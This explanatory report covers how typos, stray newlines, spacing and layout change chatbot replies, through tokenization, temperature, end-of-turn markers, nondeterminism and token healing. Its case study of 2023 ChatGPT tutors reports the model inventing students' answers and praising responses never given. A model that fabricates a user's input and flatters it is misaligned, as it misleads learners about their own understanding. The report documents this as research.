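# How Spelling Errors, Stray Newlines and Small Wording Changes Alter Chatbot Behaviour

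## How typed text becomes a chatbot's reply

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to follow it. Anything in that text can affect the reply, including details that a human reader would skip over, such as a misspelt word, an empty line or the order of two instructions. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's range of likely responses shifts when such details change but the meaning does not. Researchers mostly measure it on exam-style questions, but it also occurs in ordinary use. In *Developing Effective Educational Chatbots with ChatGPT prompts*, Koyuturk, Yavari and colleagues (2023) tried to turn ChatGPT into a tutor on social media, and the problems they list include the effect of a new line at the end of the prompt.

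Teachers now build such tutors in plain English, without programming. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 217 chatbots that 85 educators in higher education had built on Playlab, a nonprofit platform. In the 35 chatbots that reached their intended users, mostly students, the median length was 500 words for the teacher's instructions, nine words for a user's message and 141 words for a chatbot's reply. The student therefore writes very little of the text that shapes the next reply.

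### From message to prompt

In an invented but ordinary case, a teacher has set up a biology tutor with instructions to explain one idea about photosynthesis, ask one short question, wait for the answer and then give feedback. A few messages in, a student types "is it the sun that makes the plant food", nine words with no capital and no question mark.

The model never receives those nine words alone. The platform's software joins them to everything that came before, and the result is the prompt: all the text a model receives before it writes its reply. OpenAI (2025) published the exact layout for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. In that layout the student's prompt would run as follows:

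1. A short opening message that gives the model's identity, the date at which its knowledge ends, today's date and the amount of reasoning it should do.
2. The teacher's instructions. Most people call this part the system prompt. It sets the chatbot's role and rules, and the student usually cannot see it. (OpenAI's own name for it is the "developer message".)
3. The earlier messages, the student's and the chatbot's, in order.
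4. The new message.
5. The beginning of a chatbot message, with nothing in it yet.

Each message is placed in a fixed arrangement called the conversation template, where special markers, invisible in the chat window, show where the message starts and ends and give the role of its author. The template's first item is text that neither the teacher nor the student wrote. If the software fills in the date, the same question asked on Tuesday and on Wednesday produces two slightly different prompts.

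Different models need different markers. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for programmers who run open models themselves, gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Both are built on the same base model, but they use different markers, and either performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. Some sensitivity to layout is therefore intended, because training teaches models to rely on a few markers that show where one speaker ends and another begins. It is unclear why characters that don't serve this purpose, such as a blank line after the teacher's last instruction, sometimes have large effects too.

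The model carries nothing over from one reply to the next, so the software has to resend the conversation each time. Koyuturk and colleagues built a web page that did this for ChatGPT. A teacher could add hidden text in four places: before the whole conversation, after the latest message, and before or after every student message. A single request could hold only 2,048 tokens (the units of text that the next part describes), and the program cut down any conversation that outgrew this limit. The teacher could choose to keep the initial instructions and have other messages removed instead. Without that choice, a long enough chat would lose the instructions that made the chatbot act as a tutor.

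That limit has mostly stopped mattering. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, even Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, high-volume work, has room for a million tokens. Since November 2, 2026, Anthropic has also offered a beta feature that stores the conversation on its servers, so a developer's program can send only the new messages. The reply still depends on the whole conversation.

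Small oddities therefore persist. A stray newline in the teacher's instructions is part of the prompt for every reply to every student. A typing mistake in a student's first message is normally still in the prompt when the chatbot replies to the fifth.

### Tokens and weighted chance

Before the model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token is a unit of text such as a word, part of a word or a run of spaces, and each has a fixed number. OpenAI gives the example of a short reply, "2 + 2 = 4.", which becomes eight tokens numbered 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. The digit 2 is number 17 both times. The model receives these numbers instead of letters, so a misspelling or an extra space changes the series of numbers it receives. The size of the change depends on the tokenizer, which can differ between models. Anthropic warns developers moving from Claude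 Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 that the newer model's tokenizer produces more tokens for the same text.

The model uses the series of numbers to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary of up to about 200,000. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the end of the series and repeats the process. A 141-word reply takes well over a hundred draws.

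Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters each draw. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Suppose the biology tutor has written "Plants use sunlight to make" and only three tokens are in the running, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities would be:

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
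|---|---|---|---|---|
| sugar | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| food | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| energy | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens. The formula is undefined at zero, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest score.

Temperature is applied after the model has computed the scores, while a small change to the prompt alters the scores themselves. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the role of chance but not the influence of the prompt. If a stray newline raises the score of "food" above that of "sugar", a chatbot at temperature zero will write "food" every time. Differences can also grow as the reply continues, because the model uses each token it writes to compute the next one. A reply that opens with "Yes" may soon have little in common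 with one that opens with "Not quite", even if the two openings had nearly equal scores.

Playlab gives teachers a "variability (temperature)" setting, but on many newer models it is going away:

- Anthropic notes that a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail with an error if it sets a temperature.
- In Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* the company strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse answers, particularly on hard mathematical and reasoning tasks.
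- On OpenAI's developer forum, a user's table in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* has the company's reasoning models generally accepting no such setting, though GPT-5.2 takes one when its reasoning is off.

However, older models are still widely used. About two thirds of the chatbots that Liu and colleagues collected ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still accepts a temperature setting.

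### Where the reply stops

Without a signal to stop, a language model would keep continuing the text, and after a tutor's question the most natural continuation is often an answer. That signal is the end-of-turn marker, a special token that makes the software stop drawing tokens and let the student type. In OpenAI's example, the marker is token number 200002 and comes straight after the full stop in "2 + 2 = 4."

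The marker that ends a reply has a score at every step, like any other token. When a teacher writes "wait for my answer", the instruction works only if it makes the marker very probable right after the question. If the model draws another token instead, it keeps writing. Koyuturk and colleagues put "wait for my answer" after each question in their tutor's prompt. With one slightly different version of that prompt, ChatGPT said it would wait, then wrote the student's answer itself and praised it.

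The fifth item in the list above, the empty chatbot message, is included because some models need a marker showing where the reply starts. Hugging Face warns programmers that without it a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Many current models also write out reasoning before the visible reply. In OpenAI's format, this reasoning is a separate message with its own end marker, and the model produces it token by token, like the reply. In the example for "What is 2 + 2?", the model writes a note that this is simple arithmetic, then the answer. The software shows the student only the answer and usually drops the reasoning from the prompt for the next turn. A change in the student's spelling can therefore alter the hidden reasoning that the reply builds on.

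### Which changes should make no difference

Calling a chatbot brittle requires saying which changes it should withstand. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change of any size as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. To check their own alterations, the researchers had a language model judge 100 examples for each pairing of question set and alteration. Three experts also labelled 35 examples per pairing for the riskiest kinds of alteration, such as typos and deleted words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases.

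Unlike their question sets, a tutor's instructions have no answer key, so the definition has to be a little wider for a classroom. A change preserves meaning if it leaves the correct or intended response the same and removes nothing needed to give it. The number of letters changed is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. A student who types "meiosis" for "mitosis" has altered two letters and asked about a different process, while a teacher can rewrite a whole paragraph and still want the same lesson.

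This report considers several kinds of change to a prompt. Padding adds spaces, newlines or quotation marks at the start or end, while layout changes affect how the text in between is set out. Spelling changes include typing mistakes of every sort. Rewording says the same thing in other words. Reordering moves instructions or answer options around, which is harmless only where the order is not itself an instruction. Romanou and colleagues also test adding material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, which they call augmentation. This is the most debatable kind for teaching, because a persona does not change the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but a teacher who adds one to a chatbot tutor probably wants the tutor to behave differently.

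When someone makes a meaning-preserving change to the biology tutor's prompt and the reply comes out different, the difference can take three forms:

1. **The wording changes.** The tutor writes "plants use sunlight to make sugar" where it had written "with sunlight, plants make sugar".
2. **The content becomes right or wrong.** The tutor now tells the student that plants get their sugar from the soil.
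3. **The conduct changes.** The tutor explains the whole of photosynthesis in one go and never asks its question.

A difference between two replies is a failure only if the content or conduct changes. Wording varies even when the prompt stays the same, because the chatbot chooses its words by a weighted draw. A change of content in either direction is a failure, since one of the two replies is wrong. Whether a difference counts as wording or conduct depends on what the teacher asked for. One of the prompts that Koyuturk and colleagues tested told ChatGPT to address the student as "Dear". Leaving out the word would be trivial in most chatbots, but in that one it breaks an instruction.

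How a chatbot behaves deserves at least as much attention as whether its answers are correct. Liu and colleagues looked for 29 kinds of failure in 900 conversations with teachers' chatbots. The chatbot skipped a step required by the teacher in 53.8% of the conversations and gave incorrect content in 10.1%. A language model did most of the labelling, after its labels agreed well with human ones on a sample of 45 conversations, and five heavily used chatbots account for more than half of the conversations, so the exact rates may not carry over to other classrooms. The rates also cover failures from any cause, and the study did not vary the prompts to test whether spelling or layout contributed. Still, skipped steps were much more common than incorrect content, and research on prompt sensitivity tends to measure only correctness. Romanou and colleagues, for example, score each reply as correct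 or incorrect, which would not penalise a tutor that gets every fact right but never lets the student answer.

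## The newline case of 2023, and how sensitivity differs from randomness

When Koyuturk and colleagues tested ChatGPT as a tutor in 2023, it several times wrote the student's lines itself. The researchers wanted the lessons to cover social media topics such as echo chambers, fake news and pressure over body image, and they played the student in these first tests. They used the release labelled "ChatGPT Mar 23 Version", had it regenerate its reply to each prompt three times, and printed the variations only where they found them interesting.

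### A prompt that worked

One of their successful prompts is a list of short commands. ChatGPT must call the student "Cansu", the lead author's first name, and act as a teacher with a sense of humour. It must then explain one aspect of how social media algorithms work, ask one short question, wait for the answer and give feedback, repeating these steps until it has explained every aspect. The prompt repeats this block of commands for fake news and body image, so "wait for my answer" occurs three times.

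With this prompt, ChatGPT took turns with the student. In the longer of two conversations in the paper's appendix, it asked thirteen questions about the lesson and stopped after each one. ChatGPT continued the lesson even though the "student" gave curt answers with typing mistakes ("by not follwoing fake accounts", "i dont knoe"). It also waited for replies in the other conversation, which used a version of the prompt with "Dear" in place of the name.

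Both lessons had flaws. ChatGPT left the subject of algorithms after one question, although the prompt told it to cover every aspect first. It also complimented Cansu on a profile picture, possibly as the joke the prompt had asked for. Koyuturk and colleagues say the prompt still sometimes produced rigid, essay-like replies. But they describe it as robust over multiple conversations, and in the two they print, ChatGPT never speaks for the student.

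### Four prompts that failed

The trouble began when the researchers wanted ChatGPT to ask for the student's name instead of receiving it in the prompt. Their opening sentence gave ChatGPT its role and told it to "always wait for my answers". They followed this with a command to ask the student's name and use it. ChatGPT didn't ask. It explained an aspect of algorithms, asked its question and said it would wait. In the same message, it wrote a line beginning "Answer:", gave a model answer and added "You nailed it!" It did the same for fake news and body image, all without any input from the student, and ended by praising the student's "solid understanding".

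This change was bigger than Koyuturk and colleagues describe. They say it just moved the instruction about the name, but the working prompt also had a new opening sentence and included a name instead of a request for one.

They then made the request more explicit by putting "ask my name" and "wait for my answer" on the first two lines, ahead of the role. This time ChatGPT asked for the name but carried on without it. It didn't write out the student's answers either. After each question it said it would wait, left a gap, and then congratulated the student on a "great effort" or an "excellent response".

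The researchers suspected that giving ChatGPT its role after a first exchange had caused the problem, since such requests may be rare in the training data. So they moved the role back to the top and changed nothing else. ChatGPT asked for the name, greeted the student as "[Name]", and again ran through all three topics in one message, praising answers nobody had given. This result counts against their explanation. They suggested that the placeholder came from the large amount of computer code in ChatGPT's training, where placeholders are common.

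The last variant, the famous one, is the working prompt with "Dear", plus a newline at the end and no request for a name. ChatGPT asked its question, invited the student to take a moment, and then wrote "Great job!" without waiting for an answer. It told the student that they had "mentioned" past behaviour, interests and interactions with other users, which were the three factors in its own explanation a few lines earlier. It did the same with two more questions.

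The researchers suspected that fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant, may have favoured long, informative replies over conversation. This plausibly explains why ChatGPT tended to run on, but not why it waited when the prompt lacked the extra newline. An extra newline changes the tokens the model receives, so it could change the reply, but the paper doesn't explain why it would make ChatGPT run on instead of waiting.

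### "Very similar answers"

The same paper also reports the opposite result. Tests with spelling mistakes and small prompt variations gave "very similar answers", and ChatGPT "has often shown a good degree of robustness". A few pages later, the researchers describe the "brittle behavior" that prompt variations induce.

The paper gives little evidence for the favourable result. In the methods section, Koyuturk and colleagues describe an invariance test, which changes the prompt in a way that should not matter and checks that the behaviour stays acceptable. They took the idea from a study of ChatGPT as a question-answering system, which added random spelling errors to the questions or paraphrased them, then checked whether the answers remained correct. They report in the methods section that they carried out the test, but in the results section they describe a formal test as still to come,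 and they give no figures or examples from the informal one.

The formal test does not seem to have appeared since:

- In December 2023 Koyuturk and colleagues published a three-page conference version of the paper. Its table of failures still includes "imaginary students' answers" but drops the entries for the newline and for small prompt variations, perhaps only for lack of space. It has no invariance test.
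- Theophilou, Koyuturk and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits*, took the work to a high school in Palermo, where 21 students aged 16 to 18 had a two-hour workshop on ChatGPT and how to prompt it.
- Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines*, collected 642 conversations from 107 adults who asked ChatGPT to teach them about social media. Training in prompting improved both the prompts and the conversations, with no significant difference between three sets of guidelines. The participants wrote their own prompts, so the data cannot isolate the effect of one small change.

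The two findings of 2023 may not conflict. All four failing lessons would have passed a test of whether answers stay correct, because the failure was in the chatbot's conduct. ChatGPT's statements about algorithms and fake news were about as sound when it invented the student's answers as when it waited for them. Also, the spelling mistakes in the successful conversation were in the student's messages, while the damaging changes were in the teacher's instructions. Either difference could explain the mixed results, but without the data from the spelling tests this is a guess.

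### Two distributions of replies

A more basic doubt is whether the newline caused the mistake at all, since an error that follows a change to the prompt may not be due to that change. ChatGPT samples its tokens randomly, so it might sometimes have answered for the student without the newline, and sometimes have waited for the student with it.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, put the distinction formally. A prompt $x$ does not have a single reply. It has a distribution $P_x$, meaning all the replies the model might write, each with its probability. If $x'$ is the changed prompt, then

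$$\text{sensitivity} = d(P_x, P_{x'})$$

where $d$ is some measure of the distance between two distributions. Run-to-run variation is the spread inside one of them, the differences between replies to exactly the same prompt. The usual informal check, in which someone asks once, changes the prompt and asks again, takes a single draw from each distribution. Rauba and colleagues point out that any difference between the two draws could come from chance alone.

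Suppose a tutor either waits or doesn't. Let $p$ be the probability that it fails to wait with the original prompt, and $p'$ the probability with the changed one. Sensitivity is the gap $|p' - p|$, and the run-to-run variance with the original prompt is $p(1-p)$. If the tutor fails 30% of the time with both prompts, the variance is 0.21 but the sensitivity is zero. Sensitivity is greatest when the tutor always waits with one prompt and never with the other, in which case there is no run-to-run variation.

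Most real cases involve both sensitivity and randomness, and their shares of the variance can mislead. Suppose a newline raises the tutor's failure rate from 20% to 40%, and someone runs the prompt equally often with and without it. The tutor fails in 30% of all runs, so the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The average variance within the two versions is 0.20, which leaves 0.01 for the newline. The newline therefore doubles the number of failed lessons but accounts for less than 5% of the variance, and a few runs would probably not reveal its effect.

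Researchers have to run each prompt more than once to split the variance this way. Romanou and colleagues gave each version of a question to the models only once, so they cannot separate chance from the effect of the wording, and they treat their figure for the prompt's share as an upper bound. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) separates the two. For the originality of a model's ideas, the choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance and run-to-run variation for 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. The same set of replies can therefore look governed by the prompt or mostly random, depending on what the researcher measures. The 36% is not an estimate of prompt sensitivity, though, because those prompts differed by far more than a newline, and some added a persona or a required format.

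Counting is difficult with free text because hardly any two replies match word for word. Rauba and colleagues therefore compare meanings, so that "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" and "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" count as nearly the same. They collect a batch of replies to each prompt and score how similar the replies are in pairs. Pairs from the original prompt show how much replies vary when the prompt stays the same, and pairs with one reply from each prompt show how far the changed prompt's replies are from the original's. To find out whether the difference could be chance, they shuffle the replies between the two prompts many times and check how often the shuffled batches differ as much as the real ones did.

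This would catch a tutor that changed the subject. It might miss one that stopped waiting for an answer, since two long messages about social media algorithms can be very similar in meaning even if only one answers its own question. Rauba and colleagues make the general point that the test detects only differences that affect the similarity scores. Counting the replies in which the tutor waited is probably a better way to measure conduct.

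A real difference can also be too small to care about. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and asked the same about "R.A. Fisher". Over 168,700 replies to each question, the share of "Yes" replies rose from 87.0% to 94.8%. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap in that many replies. With only three replies to each question, though, all six would be "Yes" in 56% of trials, and the difference would go unnoticed.

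Their example has a flaw that also affects the newline case. In the main text, the second question differs only by the full stops, but the caption that reports the percentages words it as "Was he a great man?" The two extra words may have caused some or all of the shift.

Acharyya and colleagues conclude that, with enough replies, almost any change will be statistically significant, including many that a user would consider irrelevant. They propose comparing a change's effect with the variation across a set of harmless rewordings. If the share of "Yes" replies ranges from 85% to 95% across versions that everyone accepts as equivalent, a new version at 93% is not unusual. A teacher could apply the same idea to a tutor's failure rate, but some failures are unacceptable even if many harmless rewordings also produce them.

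### What three runs can show

Koyuturk and colleagues had three replies per prompt, or possibly four if the regenerations came on top of a first reply. Suppose the newline did nothing and ChatGPT failed to wait 30% of the time with either version. ChatGPT would wait in all three runs of the original prompt with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and would fail at least once in three runs of the newline version with probability 1 − 0.343 = 0.657. Both would happen about 23% of the time (0.343 × 0.657), making it look as if a newline with no effect had broken the tutor.

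The 30% is invented, but the result does not depend much on it:

| Failure rate of both versions | Original: no failure in three runs | Newline version: at least one failure in three | Both together | Original never fails, newline version fails all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.7% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 27.1% | 19.8% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 48.8% | 25.0% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 65.7% | 22.5% | 0.9% |
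| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 10.9% | 1.6% |

The last column shows that chance is a poor explanation, whatever the true failure rate, if all three replies to the newline version went wrong and all three to the original were fine. But the paper prints only one failing reply to the newline version and doesn't give the others' results. "Variations were reported only if interesting" could mean that the others failed in the same way and weren't worth printing, or that the printed failure was the interesting one.

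Selection makes this worse, because the researchers were searching for prompts that worked, tried many and wrote up the ones that caught their attention. If the tutor failed in one run out of ten whatever the prompt, ten harmless variants run three times each would produce at least one failure 96% of the time. The paper does not give the number of variants they tried.

*Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023), which dates from the same month as the ChatGPT release in question, measured how much ChatGPT's answers varied from run to run. It used the "regenerate response" button to repeat physics questions unchanged, and separately altered details that did not matter, so that a boy throwing a steel ball became a girl tossing a rock. About a third of GPT-3.5's answers varied significantly within ten regenerations. Altering details mostly changed its answers to problems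 it was already getting completely wrong. GPT-4's answers hardly changed in either test. The label "Mar 23 Version" does not show which of the two models Koyuturk and colleagues used, and answering physics questions is a different task from waiting for a student. Still, if they used GPT-3.5, a high rate of chance failures is easy to believe.

Some evidence, though, suggests that the working prompt's success wasn't just luck. Koyuturk and colleagues mention multiple conversations, so they apparently ran it more than three times. If it failed 30% of the time, the chance of ten conversations in a row without a failure would be under 3%. The thirteen questions in the long conversation don't count as separate tests, because once ChatGPT had stopped after the first one, the prompt for every later reply contained an example of it waiting. Koyuturk and colleagues also saw the failure with all four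 variants, and described it as one of the most surprising and frequent behaviours they encountered.

Of the four variants, however, only the newline one changes a working prompt without changing its meaning. The other three ask for the student's name, which gives ChatGPT an extra job and requires it to stop almost as soon as it starts. Their failures suggest that ChatGPT was bad at that job, and the researchers say that their later attempts to have it collect a name failed. These failures reveal little about changes that preserve the meaning. Two of the three variants differ only in whether the role comes before or after the name request, and both failed.

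Even there, it is unclear what changed. The appendix heading refers to a new line at the end of the prompt, but the comment below the transcript refers to "a space". The printed prompt also seems to be missing a word. Its first command about fake news ends with "social media", while the working prompt has "social media use". The word may have been dropped when the prompt was copied into the paper, but if ChatGPT received the prompt without it, the experiment changed two things at once.

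So the newline may have mattered, but the evidence is weak. The transcript does show that ChatGPT, after being told three times to wait, could tell the student to take a moment and then praise an answer the student had not given. A teacher would want to know about that failure even if it happened purely by chance, because in a class of thirty students it would have thirty opportunities to occur.

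### Why replies vary even at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but in practice the same prompt can still produce different replies. A change in the reply after adding a newline may therefore not be due to the newline. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why the replies still vary.

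Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so rounding can make the result of a long addition depend on its order. If a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it returns 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it subtracts the large number from itself before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A language model's scores come from enormous numbers of additions, so a different order can shift the scores very slightly.

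Thinking Machines found that when a model writes a reply, the order of addition varies with the number of other people using the service. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. A student's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server was, although no text passes from one user to another. Many engineers had blamed the chips, which work on many parts of a sum in parallel and might finish them in a different sequence each time. Thinking Machines ruled this out for model replies, and the same large multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same chip, gave identical results down to the last digit.

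These rounding differences are tiny and usually change nothing, because the leading token is well ahead. When two tokens are almost level, a rounding difference can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then diverge. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

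When the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all thousand replies were identical. This method is slower. In a test with a smaller model, a thousand short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. A teacher who uses a commercial chatbot cannot install such software, so setting the temperature to zero, where the model still allows it, reduces the variation between runs but does not eliminate it.

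If a chatbot always gave the same reply to the same prompt, running the prompt once with the newline and once without it would show whether the newline changed that reply. It would not show that newlines tend to make tutors stop waiting. In the Feynman test, a rounding error was enough to move the model from one phrase to another. A newline could have a similarly accidental effect when two continuations are almost equally likely, making the reply worse for one prompt and better for another. Finding a general tendency would require adding the newline to many different prompts and comparing how often the tutor waits with and without it.

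## Spaces, newlines and layout

Tokenizers usually attach a space to the front of the word that follows it. The same word can therefore have two token numbers, one with the space and one without. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives "February" as an example. Longer gaps may have their own tokens, and AI21's *Special tokens and whitespaces* lists one for two spaces in a row and another for four. Some tokenizers also merge a full stop with the newline after it, so pressing Enter after a prompt's final full stop can replace the last token instead of adding one.

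### One trailing space, step by step

Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) show how a single space affects the output of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*. Their prompt is an opening quotation mark followed by the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the".

1. The tokenizer cuts the prompt into nine tokens. The last two are 11, the comma, and 262, "the" with its space.
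2. GPT-2 gives token 530, "one" with a space in front, a probability of 0.98. It completes the proverb with "one-eyed man is king".
3. Someone adds a space to the end of the prompt. No word follows it yet, so the tokenizer makes it a separate token, number 220.
4. The prompt now contains the space, so the proverb has to continue with token 505, "one" without a space. Its probability is 0.0000005, about two million times lower than that of token 530 before.
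5. GPT-2 writes "ills of the world are seen" instead.

The probability drops sharply because GPT-2's training text went through the same tokenizer, which practically always encoded "one" after a space as token 530, so 220 followed by 505 almost never appeared. A lone space isn't rare, but an ordinary word hardly ever follows one. In OpenAI's "2 + 2 = 4." example, the 220 before the second 2 and before the 4 is also a lone space, because that newer tokenizer doesn't join spaces to digits.

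Vieira and colleagues call this the prompt boundary problem. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call it the partial token problem and give a condition for avoiding it:

$$\text{encode}(\text{prompt}) + \text{encode}(\text{continuation}) = \text{encode}(\text{prompt} + \text{continuation})$$

Here "encode" is the tokenizer and + joins two pieces. If the prompt and its continuation produce the same tokens separately as they do together, the prompt ends at a normal boundary. Otherwise the model has to continue from a point where its training text almost never had a break. This can happen without whitespace. When a prompt ended in "natural language processin", a small Llama model gave the missing "g" a probability of 0.002. The tokenizer has a single token for "processing", so the model had learned to expect something other than "g" after the tokens "process" and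 "in".

Early users knew that ending a prompt with whitespace could cause problems. Scott Logic (2021) describes a warning that OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out GPT-3, showed when a prompt ended this way. *Practical consequences of tokenization details* (2025) quotes someone who had language models play chess and found that open models played "much, much worse" if the list of moves ended in a space.

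A newline at the end can cause the same problem, and it may also act as a cue that a document continues. In an example from AI21, the prompt was two lines, "This is the 1st line" and "This is the 2nd line". At temperature zero, the model added a newline and then a third, fourth and fifth line in the same pattern. Such a cue might have led ChatGPT to continue instead of waiting in Koyuturk and colleagues' 2023 newline lesson, but they did not test this.

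### Repairing the boundary

The best-known fix is token healing. The software removes the last token of the prompt, then lets the model choose a new one, but only from tokens that begin with the removed text. In the proverb, it removes the lone space and considers only tokens that start with a space. The most likely is token 530, so the model again completes the proverb with the one-eyed man. Guidance is a programming tool that offers this method, and its documentation, *Token healing*, calls ending a prompt with a space "almost always a bad idea" for GPT models.

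Token healing goes back one token, which is sometimes not far enough. Vieira and colleagues give GPT-2 the prompt "Hello, worl", which the tokenizer splits into "Hello", a comma, "wor" with the space before it, and "l". GPT-2 continues with "wide", making "worlwide". Token healing removes the "l", but the most likely token beginning with "l" after "wor" is "l" again, so the prompt ends up with the same tokens.

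The exact solution is to have the model write texts from scratch and keep only those whose first characters match the prompt. This would take far too long, so Vieira and colleagues search directly for the likely token sequences that cover the prompt, including sequences whose last token runs past the prompt's end. For "Hello, worl", the sequence with the single token "world" accounts for 98.2% of the probability.

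People rarely need any of this in English. Tokenizers normally split English text just before a space, so a prompt that ends in a complete word with no space after it also ends at a token boundary. Xu and colleagues looked for cases where this doesn't hold. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, between 14% and 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation fell inside a token for six of the seven tokenizers they tried.

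Xu and colleagues then gave models a sentence or a piece of code to repeat, with the first part of the repetition already written. If that part ended at a token boundary, Qwen3-32B, an open model, continued correctly in 94% of the Chinese cases and 88% of the code cases. If it ended at a natural break that fell inside a token, the figures were 15% and 5%. Typical errors were an extra space or a skipped character. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The researchers suspect that larger models have learned their tokenizer's usual splits more thoroughly, and so assign a lower probability to the unusual sequence.

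Token healing raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 99% in Chinese, 94% in code and 83% in German, where compound words cause the problem. An exact method called ByteSampler reached 100% in all three. How much a repair helps depends heavily on the tokenizer. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) found that token healing made very little difference with the tokenizers of Llama and GPT-4, but that without it, models with another tokenizer mostly failed to write valid code on a standard programming test.

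### Raw text and chat messages

All these examples involve raw completion, in which the model continues the user's text directly. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the base version of Llama 2 works this way, while the chat version uses a conversation template. The template puts a closing marker between the user's last character and the first token of the reply, so the model starts a new message and doesn't have to finish the user's last word. Xu and colleagues therefore say that chat applications generally don't have this problem.

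The boundary problem is therefore a poor explanation for trailing whitespace effects in chatbots, including the newline lesson. But the extra token is still in the prompt and can shift the scores in other ways.

Providers' documentation reflects the difference:

- **Anthropic** lets developers write the beginning of Claude's reply, called a prefill, on Claude 4.5 and earlier models. The model continues that text directly, which brings the boundary back. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a prefill that ends in whitespace produces an error, and later models accept no prefill at all. The page sets no such rule for a user's message.
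- **OpenAI** has a help page for developers who get different replies from two of its services. OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* warns that "a single extra space, newline, or hidden character" can change the output, and tells them to check line endings and indentation too.
- **Meta** recommended trimming for its Llama chat models. mr96, in *Prompt format*, a thread on Hugging Face, quotes the company's advice to call `strip()`, a Python command that removes whitespace from both ends of a text, to avoid double spaces.

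User reports suggest that whitespace can still matter inside a chat template. On Google's developer forum, *Trailing space deterministic, comfirmed A/B test* describes a user who had Gemini 3 Flash locate about 156 objects in a photo at temperature zero. Three objects were missing from 80% of the scans, and the user traced this to a space at the end of the prompt. The fault appeared once in 35 further runs. The user did repeat the test, but the post leaves some of the set-up unclear, and one prompt with one photo can't establish a general effect.

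### Over 500 changed answers

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested single spaces on a larger scale. They gave eleven sets of questions to ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) and three sizes of Llama 2. The models had to judge, for example, whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a tweet was sarcastic and which answer fitted a reading passage. They set the temperature to zero and asked for answers in a fixed format. They then repeated every question with one space added at the start of the prompt, and again with one at the end.

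Adding a space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 predictions, roughly one in twenty. Accuracy scores barely reflect these changes, falling from 78.6% to 78.5% with the space at the start and 78.4% with it at the end. A drop of 0.2 points is a net loss of about 20 correct answers, so nearly all the changes either offset each other or replaced one wrong answer with another.

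The leading space is as far as possible from where the reply begins, so if it changes about as many answers as a trailing one, the cause can't be an unfinished token at the end. More likely, the top answers to many of these questions had nearly equal scores, and any small change in the scores could switch the answer. Run-to-run variation, which persists at temperature zero, may also account for some of the 500.

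Llama 2 gave the same answers with and without the spaces because its software trimmed them from the prompt, leaving the model with identical tokens. Researchers have also found that trailing whitespace can affect whether a model refuses a request. Romanou and colleagues tested padding, among other changes, on more recent models.

### Formats and separators

Trimming doesn't change the layout between the first and last characters. The best-known study of this layout's effects is *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which used a set of rules to generate equivalent formats for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The rules could change the capitals in a label such as "Passage", the punctuation after it, the spacing between fields and the style of numbering. The instructions, the worked examples and their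 order stayed the same.

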